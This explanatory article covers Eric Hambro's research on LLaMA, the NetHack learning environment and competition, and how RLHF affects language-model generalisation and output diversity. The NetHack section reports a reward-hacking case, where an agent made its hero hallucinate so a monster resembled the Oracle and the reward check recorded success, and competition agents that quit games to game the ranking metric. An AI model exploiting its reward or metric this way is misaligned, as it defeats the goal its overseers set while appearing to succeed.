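# Eric Hambro's research on NetHack agents, the effects of RLHF, and red teaming of language models

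## Eric Hambro's career, the LLaMA models, and the ideas the papers rely on

Eric Hambro is a machine learning researcher who worked from 2020 to 2023 at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Nearly everything publicly known about Hambro's research comes from papers with several authors. The earlier papers concern NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use to test game-playing programs. Those from 2023 onward mainly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their topics include how to build a strong model from public data, how training on human preferences changes a model's answers, whether trial and error improves a model's mathematics, and how to find inputs that make a model misbehave.

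### The career record

The fullest account of Eric Hambro's career is an undated staff-directory entry on The Org. It lists a BA and an MSci in experimental and theoretical physics from Cambridge, and an MSc in machine learning from University College London (UCL). It then lists, without dates, jobs in financial software at Bloomberg, consulting at Recognitive.AI, and engineering and research at the AI company PROWLER.io. Hambro was next a research engineer at Facebook AI from September 2020 to November 2023, working on infrastructure and evaluation for language model training and on methods that learn from recorded data. The last job in the entry is at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from December 2023.

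Hambro's years at Meta are well supported. The NetHack Challenge (2021) team page lists Hambro as a research engineer at FAIR, and several papers give Meta as Hambro's affiliation. The end date also looks right. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, March 2024) has the footnote "Work done while at Meta" beside Hambro's name, which usually means that the person has since left.

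The evidence for the Anthropic job is weaker, since only The Org names that employer. Another directory entry, LLMpeople's *Eric Hambro*, last reviewed in March 2026, describes Hambro as a "machine learning researcher and entrepreneur" and doesn't mention Anthropic. LLMpeople's editors took that description partly from Hambro's own website, which makes it more credible. But they also credit Hambro with a report on CWM, a code-writing model that Meta released in 2025, well after the departure date in The Org. Hambro probably joined Anthropic at the end of 2023 and may have since started a company, but the present role is uncertain.

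Hambro's only UCL degree on record is the master's. Hambro is sometimes described as a PhD graduate of the university's DARK (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge) Lab, a reinforcement learning group, but there is no good evidence for this. A mirrored copy of the lab's web page names five past doctoral students, and Hambro is not among them. The copy could be incomplete, but the affiliations on the papers agree with it. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) lists Mikayel Samvelyan, who did take a doctorate at the lab, under both Meta and UCL, and Hambro under Meta alone. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) lists Robert Kirk under UCL and Hambro under Meta.

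The mistake is easy to understand, because Hambro published with much of the lab. His co-authors Kirk, Samvelyan and Minqi Jiang were doctoral students there, and Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, also co-authors, are on its faculty. The faculty also includes Roberta Raileanu, an honorary lecturer who worked at Meta. She is a co-author on all ten entries in ML Anthology's bibliography of Hambro's publications, *Hambro, Eric*.

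Hambro is not known to have discussed AI safety or risk in any essay or interview. His only known recorded talk, *The NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and Chakraborty, 2021), is about a game-playing competition.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A "7B" model has about seven billion parameters. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

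Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. Engineers feed the network an enormous body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does little else reliably. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

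Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to a far smaller and more selective set of prompts paired with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. But somebody has to write those answers, and people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

A reward model uses that easier skill. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then train a second network to give each answer a score r, usually so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50%, and it approaches certainty as the gap grows. The score normally arrives once, when the answer is complete, as Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) explain in *GLoRe*, so it doesn't identify which sentence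 earned the credit.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. The system follows a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. In NetHack, the policy takes in the current screen and returns a key to press. A language model is also a policy, which takes in the prompt plus the text so far and returns the next token. In their paper on reasoning, Havrilla and colleagues write the aim as maximising the expected value of R(A), where A is an answer that the policy π gives to a question Q, and R is the reward. The algorithm samples answers, scores them, changes the parameters to make the better-scoring answers more likely, and repeats.

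Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. Engineers usually start from the SFT model, have it answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and train it by RL on the scores. Most versions subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the SFT model. The reward model is only a rough substitute for human judgement, and a policy optimized hard enough against it tends to produce answers that score well but that people would dislike.

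SFT trains a model on text from other sources, while RLHF trains it on its own outputs. Much of the research by Kirk and colleagues and by Havrilla and colleagues depends on this difference.

### LLaMA

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of base models, so it is almost entirely about pretraining. Hambro is the ninth of its fourteen authors, all at Meta AI. The paper does not list each author's contributions. The Org describes Hambro's job as infrastructure and evaluation, which would fit several parts of the project.

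The models came in four sizes: 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had shown that, for a fixed training budget, a smaller model trained on more text performs better than a larger one trained on less. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that this calculation leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Since a developer pays for training once but keeps paying to run the model, it can make sense to train a small model on much more text than Hoffmann's rule would call for. Under that rule, a 10-billion-parameter model would be trained on 200 billion tokens, but the LLaMA team found that its 7B model was still improving after a trillion. The team trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Training the 65B model took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips.

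All of LLaMA's training text came from publicly available sources, which was unusual among the strongest models of the time. Web pages from the CommonCrawl archive made up 67% of the mixture, and C4, a cleaned-up collection from the same archive, made up another 15%. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The team removed duplicates and low-quality pages, partly with a classifier trained to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random ones. Anyone could download the data, but some of it was copyrighted, including most of the books in Books3, one of the two book collections.

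The main result was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on most benchmarks. It led on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests with figures for both models, by margins ranging from 0.3 points on HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, to almost 18 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 46.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%. GPT-3 was nearly three years old and had trained on only about 300 billion tokens, so the result is better evidence for the value of extra text than for any new design. The result mattered in practice because a 13B model runs on a single graphics chip.

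The 65B model had a more mixed record against its contemporaries. It scored 63.4% on MMLU, behind DeepMind's Chinchilla (67.5%) and Google's PaLM (69.3%), and the team suspected that the training data had too few books and academic papers. A short round of SFT on instructions raised the score to 68.9%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, LLaMA-65B beat Minerva-62B, a Google model with extra mathematical training, only when each model answered 100 times and the most common answer counted (69.7% to 68.5%). With one answer per problem, Minerva was ahead, 52.4% to 50.9%, so Touvron and colleagues' claim that LLaMA-65B outperforms it on GSM8K needs qualifying.

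The team also tested the models for toxicity, bias and falsehood. To measure toxicity, they had the models complete about 100,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, and an automatic service scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. They ran the prompts with and without an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased. To measure truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out false answers.

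| LLaMA model | Toxicity, plain prompts | Toxicity, with request for respect | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.106 | 0.081 | 33% |
| 13B | 0.104 | 0.095 | 47% |
| 33B | 0.107 | 0.087 | 52% |
| 65B | 0.128 | 0.141 | 57% |

The largest LLaMA model, 65B, was the most truthful and also the most toxic. Asking for respectful language lowered the toxicity scores of the three smaller models but raised that of the 65B model, and the team did not explain why. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity comparisons with other companies' models are shaky, because they did not control the scoring service and sampling methods differed between papers. The truthfulness result is firmer. LLaMA-65B did better than the largest GPT-3 model, which scored 28% on the same test, but it still gave untruthful answers more than 40% of the time.

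CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, so a score of 50 would mean no preference. LLaMA-65B scored 66.6 on average, compared with 67.2 for GPT-3 and 69.5 for OPT, an earlier Meta model. LLaMA-65B was about ten points worse than OPT on religion but more than ten points better on race. WinoGender tests how well a model identifies whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people at work. The 65B model was right 81.7% of the time with "their", "them" or "someone". With masculine pronouns it was right 72.1% of the time, falling to 63.3% when the correct answer was an occupation that mostly women hold. Its answers seem to have depended partly on the usual gender of the job.

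These tests measure models after pretraining but before any RLHF, so they show what the models learned from a filtered sample of the web. They are a poor guide to how a finished chatbot would behave. The team called them insufficient for understanding the risks.

On its page for *LLaMA*, dated February 24, 2023, Meta promised to release all the models "to the research community". It gave the weights (the trained parameters) to researchers who applied. The licence ruled out commercial use, according to *From Words to Watts* (2023), a study of language models' energy use. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. After that, Meta had no practical way to decide who used the models or to withdraw them.

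LLaMA's scores are now history, and later models with downloadable weights have far surpassed them.

Hambro was also the sixth of nine authors of Toolformer, a 2023 paper on training a language model to call outside tools such as a calculator or a search engine.

Touvron and colleagues hoped that releasing LLaMA's weights would help others make language models more robust and less toxic. Some of that work took place at Meta, on LLaMA's successors, and Hambro co-authored it. Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama 2 models to solve mathematics problems, and Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Llama 2 and Llama 3 give unsafe answers.

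## The NetHack projects: a test environment, a competition and a dataset

Hambro's research at Meta began with NetHack, a text-based game first released in 1987. The player must guide a hero down through more than 50 dungeon levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, then escape with it through five very hard final levels and offer it to a god. Players call this "ascending", and many need years to do it once.

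Several features make the game hard for a learning program. NetHack generates new levels for every game, so a memorised route is useless. Death is permanent, and the next hero starts at the top of a new dungeon. The screen shows only what the hero has seen so far, and levels can hide doors and passages. Winning games often last tens or even hundreds of thousands of turns, which makes it difficult for an RL algorithm to identify which early choices led to a late success.

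NetHack's score rises with depth, kills, gold and knowledge of magical items. It is a convenient reward, but it tracks progress only loosely. Some experts win with as few points as they can, and a cautious program can collect points near the entrance without getting closer to the Amulet.

### The NetHack Learning Environment

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced the software that lets programs play NetHack. All three of Hambro's NetHack projects run on this software. Hambro, who joined Facebook later in 2020, is not one of the paper's seven authors and appears only in its acknowledgements.

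At each step the agent receives a grid of 21 by 79 symbols showing the map, the hero's statistics (such as health, hunger and depth), the latest text message and the inventory. It then chooses one of 93 actions: 16 are movements and the rest are commands such as eat, kick or pray. On a laptop the environment ran about 14,400 steps a second, compared with about 900 for an Atari game and 60 for a Minecraft environment. At those speeds a billion steps takes 19 hours in NetHack and more than six months in Minecraft.

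The environment came with seven tasks, each with its own reward. One task gives an agent 100 points for reaching the stairs, another gives it the value of the gold it picks up, and a third gives it the increase in the game's score. Küttler and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps on each task. The agents reached the stairs in 50% to 80% of games, depending on the hero, and learned to kick down locked doors on the way. On the score task, they averaged 748 points as a monk but only 11 as a tourist, a much weaker hero. They failed to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, in all but one lucky game.

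That last task had a loophole. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how an agent exploited it after training with Motif, a method that adds rewards based on a language model's judgments of progress. The agent learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which made its hero hallucinate, so that every monster kept changing its appearance. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The reward function checked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the hero, so it recorded a success.

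Küttler and colleagues would call NetHack solved only when an agent wins ten games in a row, with random heroes in dungeons it has never seen. They thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended using the game's score to measure progress in the meantime.

### MiniHack

When an agent dies in the full game, it is hard to tell which ability it lacked. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool for building small levels from NetHack's monsters, objects and rules, so that researchers can test one ability at a time. Hambro is the sixth of the paper's ten authors.

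A researcher describes a level in the language that NetHack's own developers use. A small example, modelled on those in the paper, looks like this:

```
MAZE: "apple_room", ' '
GEOMETRY: center, center
MAP
---------
|.......|
|.......|
|.......|
---------
ENDMAP
OBJECT: ('%', "apple"), random
MONSTER: ('B', "bat"), (4,2)
```

The map shows walls and floor, and the last two lines put an apple on a random square and a bat in the middle. MiniHack compiles the text into a playable level and connects it to the standard interface for RL programs. One more line, in Python, makes eating the apple the goal. Since the apple's position changes from game to game, the agent has to learn to look for it. The researcher can then make the task harder one line at a time. In one of the paper's levels, the apple is in a labyrinth with a Minotaur, and the agent must find a wand and use it to kill the Minotaur.

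Samvelyan and colleagues found that standard RL methods did well on simple levels but often failed completely after modest changes. All three methods they tried solved a small room with a key and a locked door, but none solved a larger version. Agents learned to zap a wand at a monster or eat a given item, but made no progress when they had to discover a sequence of such steps among distracting objects.

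In a more encouraging experiment, the team had a second network design the training levels and rewarded it for levels on which the learner did much worse than another agent. This reward favours levels that are hard but possible. The learner trained only in rooms of 5 by 5 squares, yet it improved on an unseen two-room level with monsters, lava and locked doors. Ordinary training on that level had produced no progress. Samvelyan (2024) later brought MiniHack and Rainbow Teaming together as work on robustness, in the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, and thanked Hambro as a close collaborator.

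### The NetHack Challenge

The next project, the NetHack Challenge, was a 144-day competition attached to the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Hambro had a more prominent part in this one, as one of two lead organisers alongside Sharada Mohanty of the competition platform AIcrowd. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*.

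Teams could train a neural network, write rules by hand or mix the two. Their agents could use the full keyboard and had to play whichever character the game assigned. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. Since no agent came close to winning, the median determined the order. The competition drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions, and the finalists played 4,096 games per evaluation.

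Symbolic agents took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. Even that entry, by a team called RAPH, was a hybrid that used a neural network for fighting and hand-written code for exploring, eating and inventory management. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap between symbolic and neural agents at more than four times, which may be because it compares symbolic agents with purely neural entries.

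AutoAscend has two main parts. One reads the screen and keeps a record of the game, including levels the hero has left, the contents of bags and which monsters are peaceful. The other chooses among strategies that can interrupt one another. Combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat when the hero is badly hurt. In combat, the program scores 34 possible actions, such as attacking or moving in each direction, and takes the best one. The hero eats safe, fresh corpses, then stored rations if hungry, and prays when fainting from hunger, but at most once every 500 turns. The damage calculations come from NetHack's source code and the players' wiki.

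A score of 5,300 is still modest, since players call anything under 2,000 a beginner's score. Results depended heavily on the character played. About one in 20 of AutoAscend's games as a Valkyrie, a strong fighting class, passed 30,000 points.

Some teams also designed their agents more to rank well than to make progress in the game. Once a game passed a certain score, further points did little to raise the median and used up evaluation time, so some agents quit. Quitting ended 46% of games for the top neural-track entry and 44% for the second-placed symbolic one. Other agents stayed on the first level, where weak heroes were safer from monsters but tended to starve. Hambro and colleagues recommended that future competitions use a measure closer to real progress.

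### Was the result a limit of reinforcement learning?

Hambro and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to what each approach makes easy. A programmer can write "find Minetown" as a strategy, while an RL agent has to discover such a plan from single keystrokes and rare rewards. Nobody had a good way to give an RL agent the contents of the wiki. RL algorithms were also poor at connecting an action with consequences thousands of steps later.

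The competition is weak evidence of a limit on RL itself, because the first two reasons are partly about knowledge. AutoAscend started with its developers' understanding of the game, while most neural agents started with almost no knowledge of it. RAPH's success in the neural track suggests that learning and hand-written knowledge work well together.

Computing limits probably mattered less. The organisers ran each entry on a machine with four processors and one graphics chip, and the final evaluation allowed about a day, or 21 seconds per game on average. That would have ruled out very large networks, but AutoAscend faced the same limit. Teams trained on their own hardware. KakaoBrain, which entered the best purely neural agent, trained each of its policies for 10 billion steps, ten times as many as in the 2020 experiments, and still lost badly. Much larger training runs might have done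 better, but no team tested one in the competition.

Five years later, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*. They had the same language models play NetHack with either single commands or a library of 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. Without any NetHack training, 14 models averaged 84 points with commands and 318 with skills. The team then trained two small models with RL. One, Qwen-3.5-4B, improved from 36 to 335 points with commands and from 216 to 675 with skills.

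So RL worked in both conditions, but it worked better on top of built-in knowledge. Averaged over the two models, skills made the gain in dungeon depth 7.2 times as large, but the gain in score only about 1.7 times as large. Knowledge explains only part of this difference between the agents with and without skills. One skill can carry out many keystrokes, so skills also shortened the chain of decisions, which was the third difficulty that Hambro and colleagues had named. The agents with skills could therefore see more of the game in the same number of training updates.

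### *Dungeons and Data*

Another way to give a neural network knowledge of the game is to show it games played by better players. Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) published a large collection of games for this purpose in *Dungeons and Data*. Hambro is the first of the paper's seven authors.

The human part contains about 1.5 million games by 48,454 people, played on the public server nethack.alt.org between 2009 and 2020. These games include nearly 10 billion steps and about 22,000 wins. The other part contains about 110,000 games and 3.5 billion steps played by AutoAscend. The team compressed the human games from 38 terabytes to 229 gigabytes, small enough for a $30 drive, so that academic groups could use them.

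Most human games were poor, with a median score of 836, but a few extremely good ones raised the mean to 127,218. AutoAscend's median was 5,422, which placed it in the top 7% of all players and the top 15% of those who had passed the beginner's threshold.

For the human games, the server stored what appeared on the player's screen and when, but not which keys the player pressed or how the score changed from step to step. Ordinary imitation learning, which is SFT applied to a game, needs pairs of situations and actions. Offline RL, which learns from recorded games without playing new ones, also needs rewards, so neither method can use the human games directly. For AutoAscend's games, Hambro's team extended the file format to store keys and scores too.

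As a workaround, the team trained a second network to guess which key had been pressed between two successive screens, and then had the agent imitate the guesses. But this network had learned from an agent that pressed keys at random and so saw very little of NetHack. The baseline results below are mean scores with random heroes, each averaged over ten training runs.

| Training method | Recorded games used | Mean score |
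|---|---|---|
| RL alone | None | 868 |
| Imitation alone | AutoAscend | 554 |
| RL plus imitation | AutoAscend | 1,282 |
| Imitation of guessed actions | Human | 5 |
| RL plus imitation of guessed actions | Human | 884 |

AutoAscend's own games averaged 10,105 points, about eight times the best result in the table. Offline RL did worse than simple imitation, and no offline RL method averaged more than 160 points. Adding the human games to RL hardly changed the final score, although Hambro and colleagues found that it made training steadier. These baselines used a fairly small network and 1.5 billion steps of training, so they show that the data was hard to use with the methods of 2022, but not how much an agent could eventually learn from it.

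### Later results

Piterbarg and colleagues studied the same problem using their own set of AutoAscend games, which also recorded the program's strategy at each moment. By combining this information with a better network and RL, they raised the median score 25% above that of earlier neural agents that also learned by playing. Their agents still could not match the best symbolic agents, and they found that scaling up alone would not close the gap. In late 2024, *Syllabus*, a paper on RL training software, still described RL from live play as behind both hand-written agents and imitation.

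Much of the recent work uses language models trained on text that includes information about NetHack. BALROG, a benchmark of language models on games, includes both NetHack and MiniHack. For NetHack, it replaces the in-game score with a measure based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reached. This measure is the percentage of human games that reached a similar point and were eventually won. An agent that descends quickly may reach a deep level with a much weaker hero than a human would have there, so its score probably overstates its chance of winning.

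In the study by Cupiał and colleagues, the highest-scoring trained agent averaged 5.25% on this measure. It was a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, trained first to imitate a larger model's games and then with RL. It used the hand-written skills throughout.

The highest figures come from much larger models without NetHack-specific training. The highest published score for a single game on BALROG's leaderboard was 20.6%, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached in the best of five attempts. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) then gave models programming tools and a searchable log of everything that had happened. With this setup, GPT-5.6 reached 25.7% in its best first game.

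Fox and colleagues also let each agent play five games in a row and keep its log between games. GPT-5.6's best game in each set of five averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log, and its best game overall reached 40.8%. But all five games in a set used the same random seed, so the log could contain facts about that dungeon as well as general lessons. The 40.8% is therefore not comparable with single-attempt results, and it would not count towards the standard set by Küttler and colleagues, which requires unseen dungeons. Fox and colleagues did not run AutoAscend, the 2021 winner, so it is unclear how far these models have overtaken it.

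## How reinforcement learning changes a language model: generalisation, diversity and reasoning

The RL agents that played NetHack began with almost no knowledge of the game, whereas a pretrained language model can already write fluent answers when RL begins. Hambro co-authored two papers on how RL changes such a model. Kirk and colleagues studied how RLHF affects a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs and the variety of those answers. Havrilla and colleagues studied whether RL makes a model better at mathematics.

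### The RLHF experiment

The RLHF study appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Robert Kirk led it and ran most of the experiments. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Hambro "programmed earlier versions of the RLHF training code". All the authors discussed the experiments and edited the paper.

Kirk and colleagues compared three systems built on LLaMA 7B: an SFT model, the same model after RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization), and best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. PPO is a standard RL algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Best-of-16 uses a reward model but no RL, so it helps separate the effects of the two. It also takes a lot of compute, because every reply requires 16 attempts.

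The systems performed two tasks, summarisation and instruction following. For summarisation, the team trained them on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons, then tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. The news articles tested out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which is performance on inputs of a different kind from the training data. For instruction following, the team tested trained models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, on familiar kinds of instruction and on two OOD sets. AlpacaEval mixes instructions from other public datasets. Sequential Instructions contains requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. Each system's win rate was the share of its answers that GPT-4 judged better than a reference answer.

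During RLHF on the summaries, the policy earned this reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − 0.05 · D_KL(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x))

RM is the reward model's score. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy π_RL has moved from the SFT model π_SFT. It is the average of log(π_RL/π_SFT) over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. If the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the SFT model would, the logarithm is 2.3, and multiplying by the weight of 0.05 makes that answer's penalty about 0.12. The weight sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given amount of drift.

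### Generalisation

RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on every test set, whether or not the set resembled the training data. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF at summarisation but worse at following instructions.

A model can win on unfamiliar inputs because it is better overall, so the team also calculated a generalisation gap, the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. The gaps were similar for all three systems on news articles and AlpacaEval. RLHF had a clearly smaller gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest shift. In direct comparisons, however, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. The results support the paper's summary that RLHF "generalises better than SFT" well if that means absolute performance on unfamiliar inputs, but much less if it means a smaller drop in performance.

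The reliance on GPT-4 as a judge is another weakness. On existing sets of human comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The team also checked GPT-4's judgments of the team's own models by having two people rate each summary for 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, while the human raters preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. GPT-4's percentages amount to six wins for RLHF and two for SFT, so the sample is too small to show that GPT-4 was wrong, but the human ratings don't support RLHF's advantage on news.

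In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated much of the summarisation test with newer models and a newer AI judge. Their training methods included GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rates below are for Llama-3.1-8B after training on Reddit alone.

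| Method | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| RLHF with PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| RL with GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |

All three preference-based methods beat SFT on news by more than 20 points, which supports the main finding of Kirk and colleagues. But the gap can mislead. In the table, PPO has the most favourable gap partly because it made the model worse at summarising Reddit posts, and DPO has the least favourable because it did so well on them. With a second model, OLMo-3-7B, PPO and GRPO beat SFT on news by only three or four points, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the starting model.

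Kirk and colleagues did not establish why RLHF generalises better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers one explanation. SFT spreads the model's probability to cover all the example answers, which can displace existing knowledge. RL adjusts answers the model already gives and can leave the rest of its knowledge unchanged.

### How to measure diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ. Kirk and colleagues used three measures:

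- Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts the different words and short word sequences in a set of answers, with a correction for length.
- The Sentence-BERT measure turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It is 1 minus the average similarity between those lists.
- The NLI (natural language inference) measure uses a model that detects whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

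Suppose a model summarises one post as "Her boss refused the leave" and then as "The manager denied her time off". EAD is high because the wording differs, but the other two measures are low because the meaning is nearly the same and each sentence implies the other. If the second summary were "Her boss approved the leave", EAD would fall because most of the words would match, while the NLI score would rise because the summaries would contradict each other.

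The team applied each measure in two ways. For per-input diversity, they compared 16 answers to the same prompt and averaged the result over 500 prompts. For across-input diversity, they compared one answer from each of the 500 prompts. A model that always gives the same summary of a post, but a different one for each post, has no per-input diversity but high across-input diversity.

### Less variety after RLHF

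RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity in wording and meaning. It also reduced across-input diversity in both, though by much less. The NLI measure showed no meaningful difference in either kind of diversity. Best-of-16 had about as much across-input diversity in wording and meaning as SFT, or more, so the reward model alone cannot explain why RLHF reduced it. Kirk and colleagues took the reduction in across-input diversity as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few types whatever the prompt.

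These results come only from summarisation. The team saw no meaningful differences in early tests on instruction following, possibly because the measures suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write long ones. Variety matters little in a summary, but more in fiction or in red teaming, where researchers need many different prompts that might make a model misbehave.

The team tried KL penalty weights from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that higher penalties lowered per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse. A stronger penalty might be expected to restore diversity, since it holds the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The team did not explain why it had the opposite effect.

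### The objective as a cause of collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argued that diversity would often disappear even if training worked perfectly. The policy that earns the most under a KL-penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model, R is the reward before the penalty and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, their final probabilities differ by a factor of exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

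With the KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 used by Kirk and colleagues, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by only about 7, but a difference of 1 multiplies it by about 485 million. In a standard reward model, a difference of 1 means that people prefer the better answer about 73% of the time. Perfect training would therefore make the model choose the better answer over the other almost every time, even though only a moderate majority of people prefer it.

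When two answers earn equal rewards, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so a correct but unusual answer stays less likely than a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small model equally for producing the number 1 or the number 2. In all but one run with the ordinary method, the model ended up giving only one number, usually the one it had favoured before. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because it predicts that the original proportions would stay the same. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure.

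GX-Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy called MARA, which raises the reward of unusual good answers by just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the ideal policy. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The benefit was smaller on creative questions, where MARA increased the number of distinct kinds of answer but diversity of meaning was still lower than the starting model's.

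The theory doesn't explain the penalty result of Kirk and colleagues, because a larger β should bring the ideal policy closer to the SFT model and its variety. Real training may stop far from the ideal policy, and Kirk and colleagues varied the penalty on only one task. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, got a result more in line with the theory when they trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models increasingly took that side by default. They also became worse at arguing or choosing the other side when told to, and a weaker KL penalty made this decline worse.

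### Diversity among good answers, and where it is lost

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures diversity only among good answers, because a model that writes nonsense can otherwise score very well. In the main test, models wrote programs for 108 open-ended tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results.

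By this standard, models trained on preferences produced more useful variety than SFT or base models. Their valid programs were less varied as a group, but they wrote so many more of them that the total number of different valid programs was higher. For example, a model whose 16 attempts include 4 valid programs, all different, yields 4 usable ideas, while one with 16 valid programs of only 6 kinds yields 6. This is compatible with the result from Kirk and colleagues, but because they measured all the summaries regardless of quality, their result cannot show whether a user who wants several good answers would be worse off.

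Kirk and colleagues also used the SFT model as their baseline, so their study could not show how much diversity SFT itself had removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity at every stage of post-training for the 7B versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, on 15 tasks. The figures are changes in diversity of meaning as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

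| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both of the full training sequences, SFT removed the most variety and RL changed little. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety early. Kirk and colleagues used human-written Reddit summaries for SFT, so their SFT model may have had more variety left for RL to remove. Olmo's RL stage also differed from theirs, as it had no KL penalty and relied heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The results rule out RL as the only cause of lost variety, but because of these differences they don't show that RLHF is harmless.

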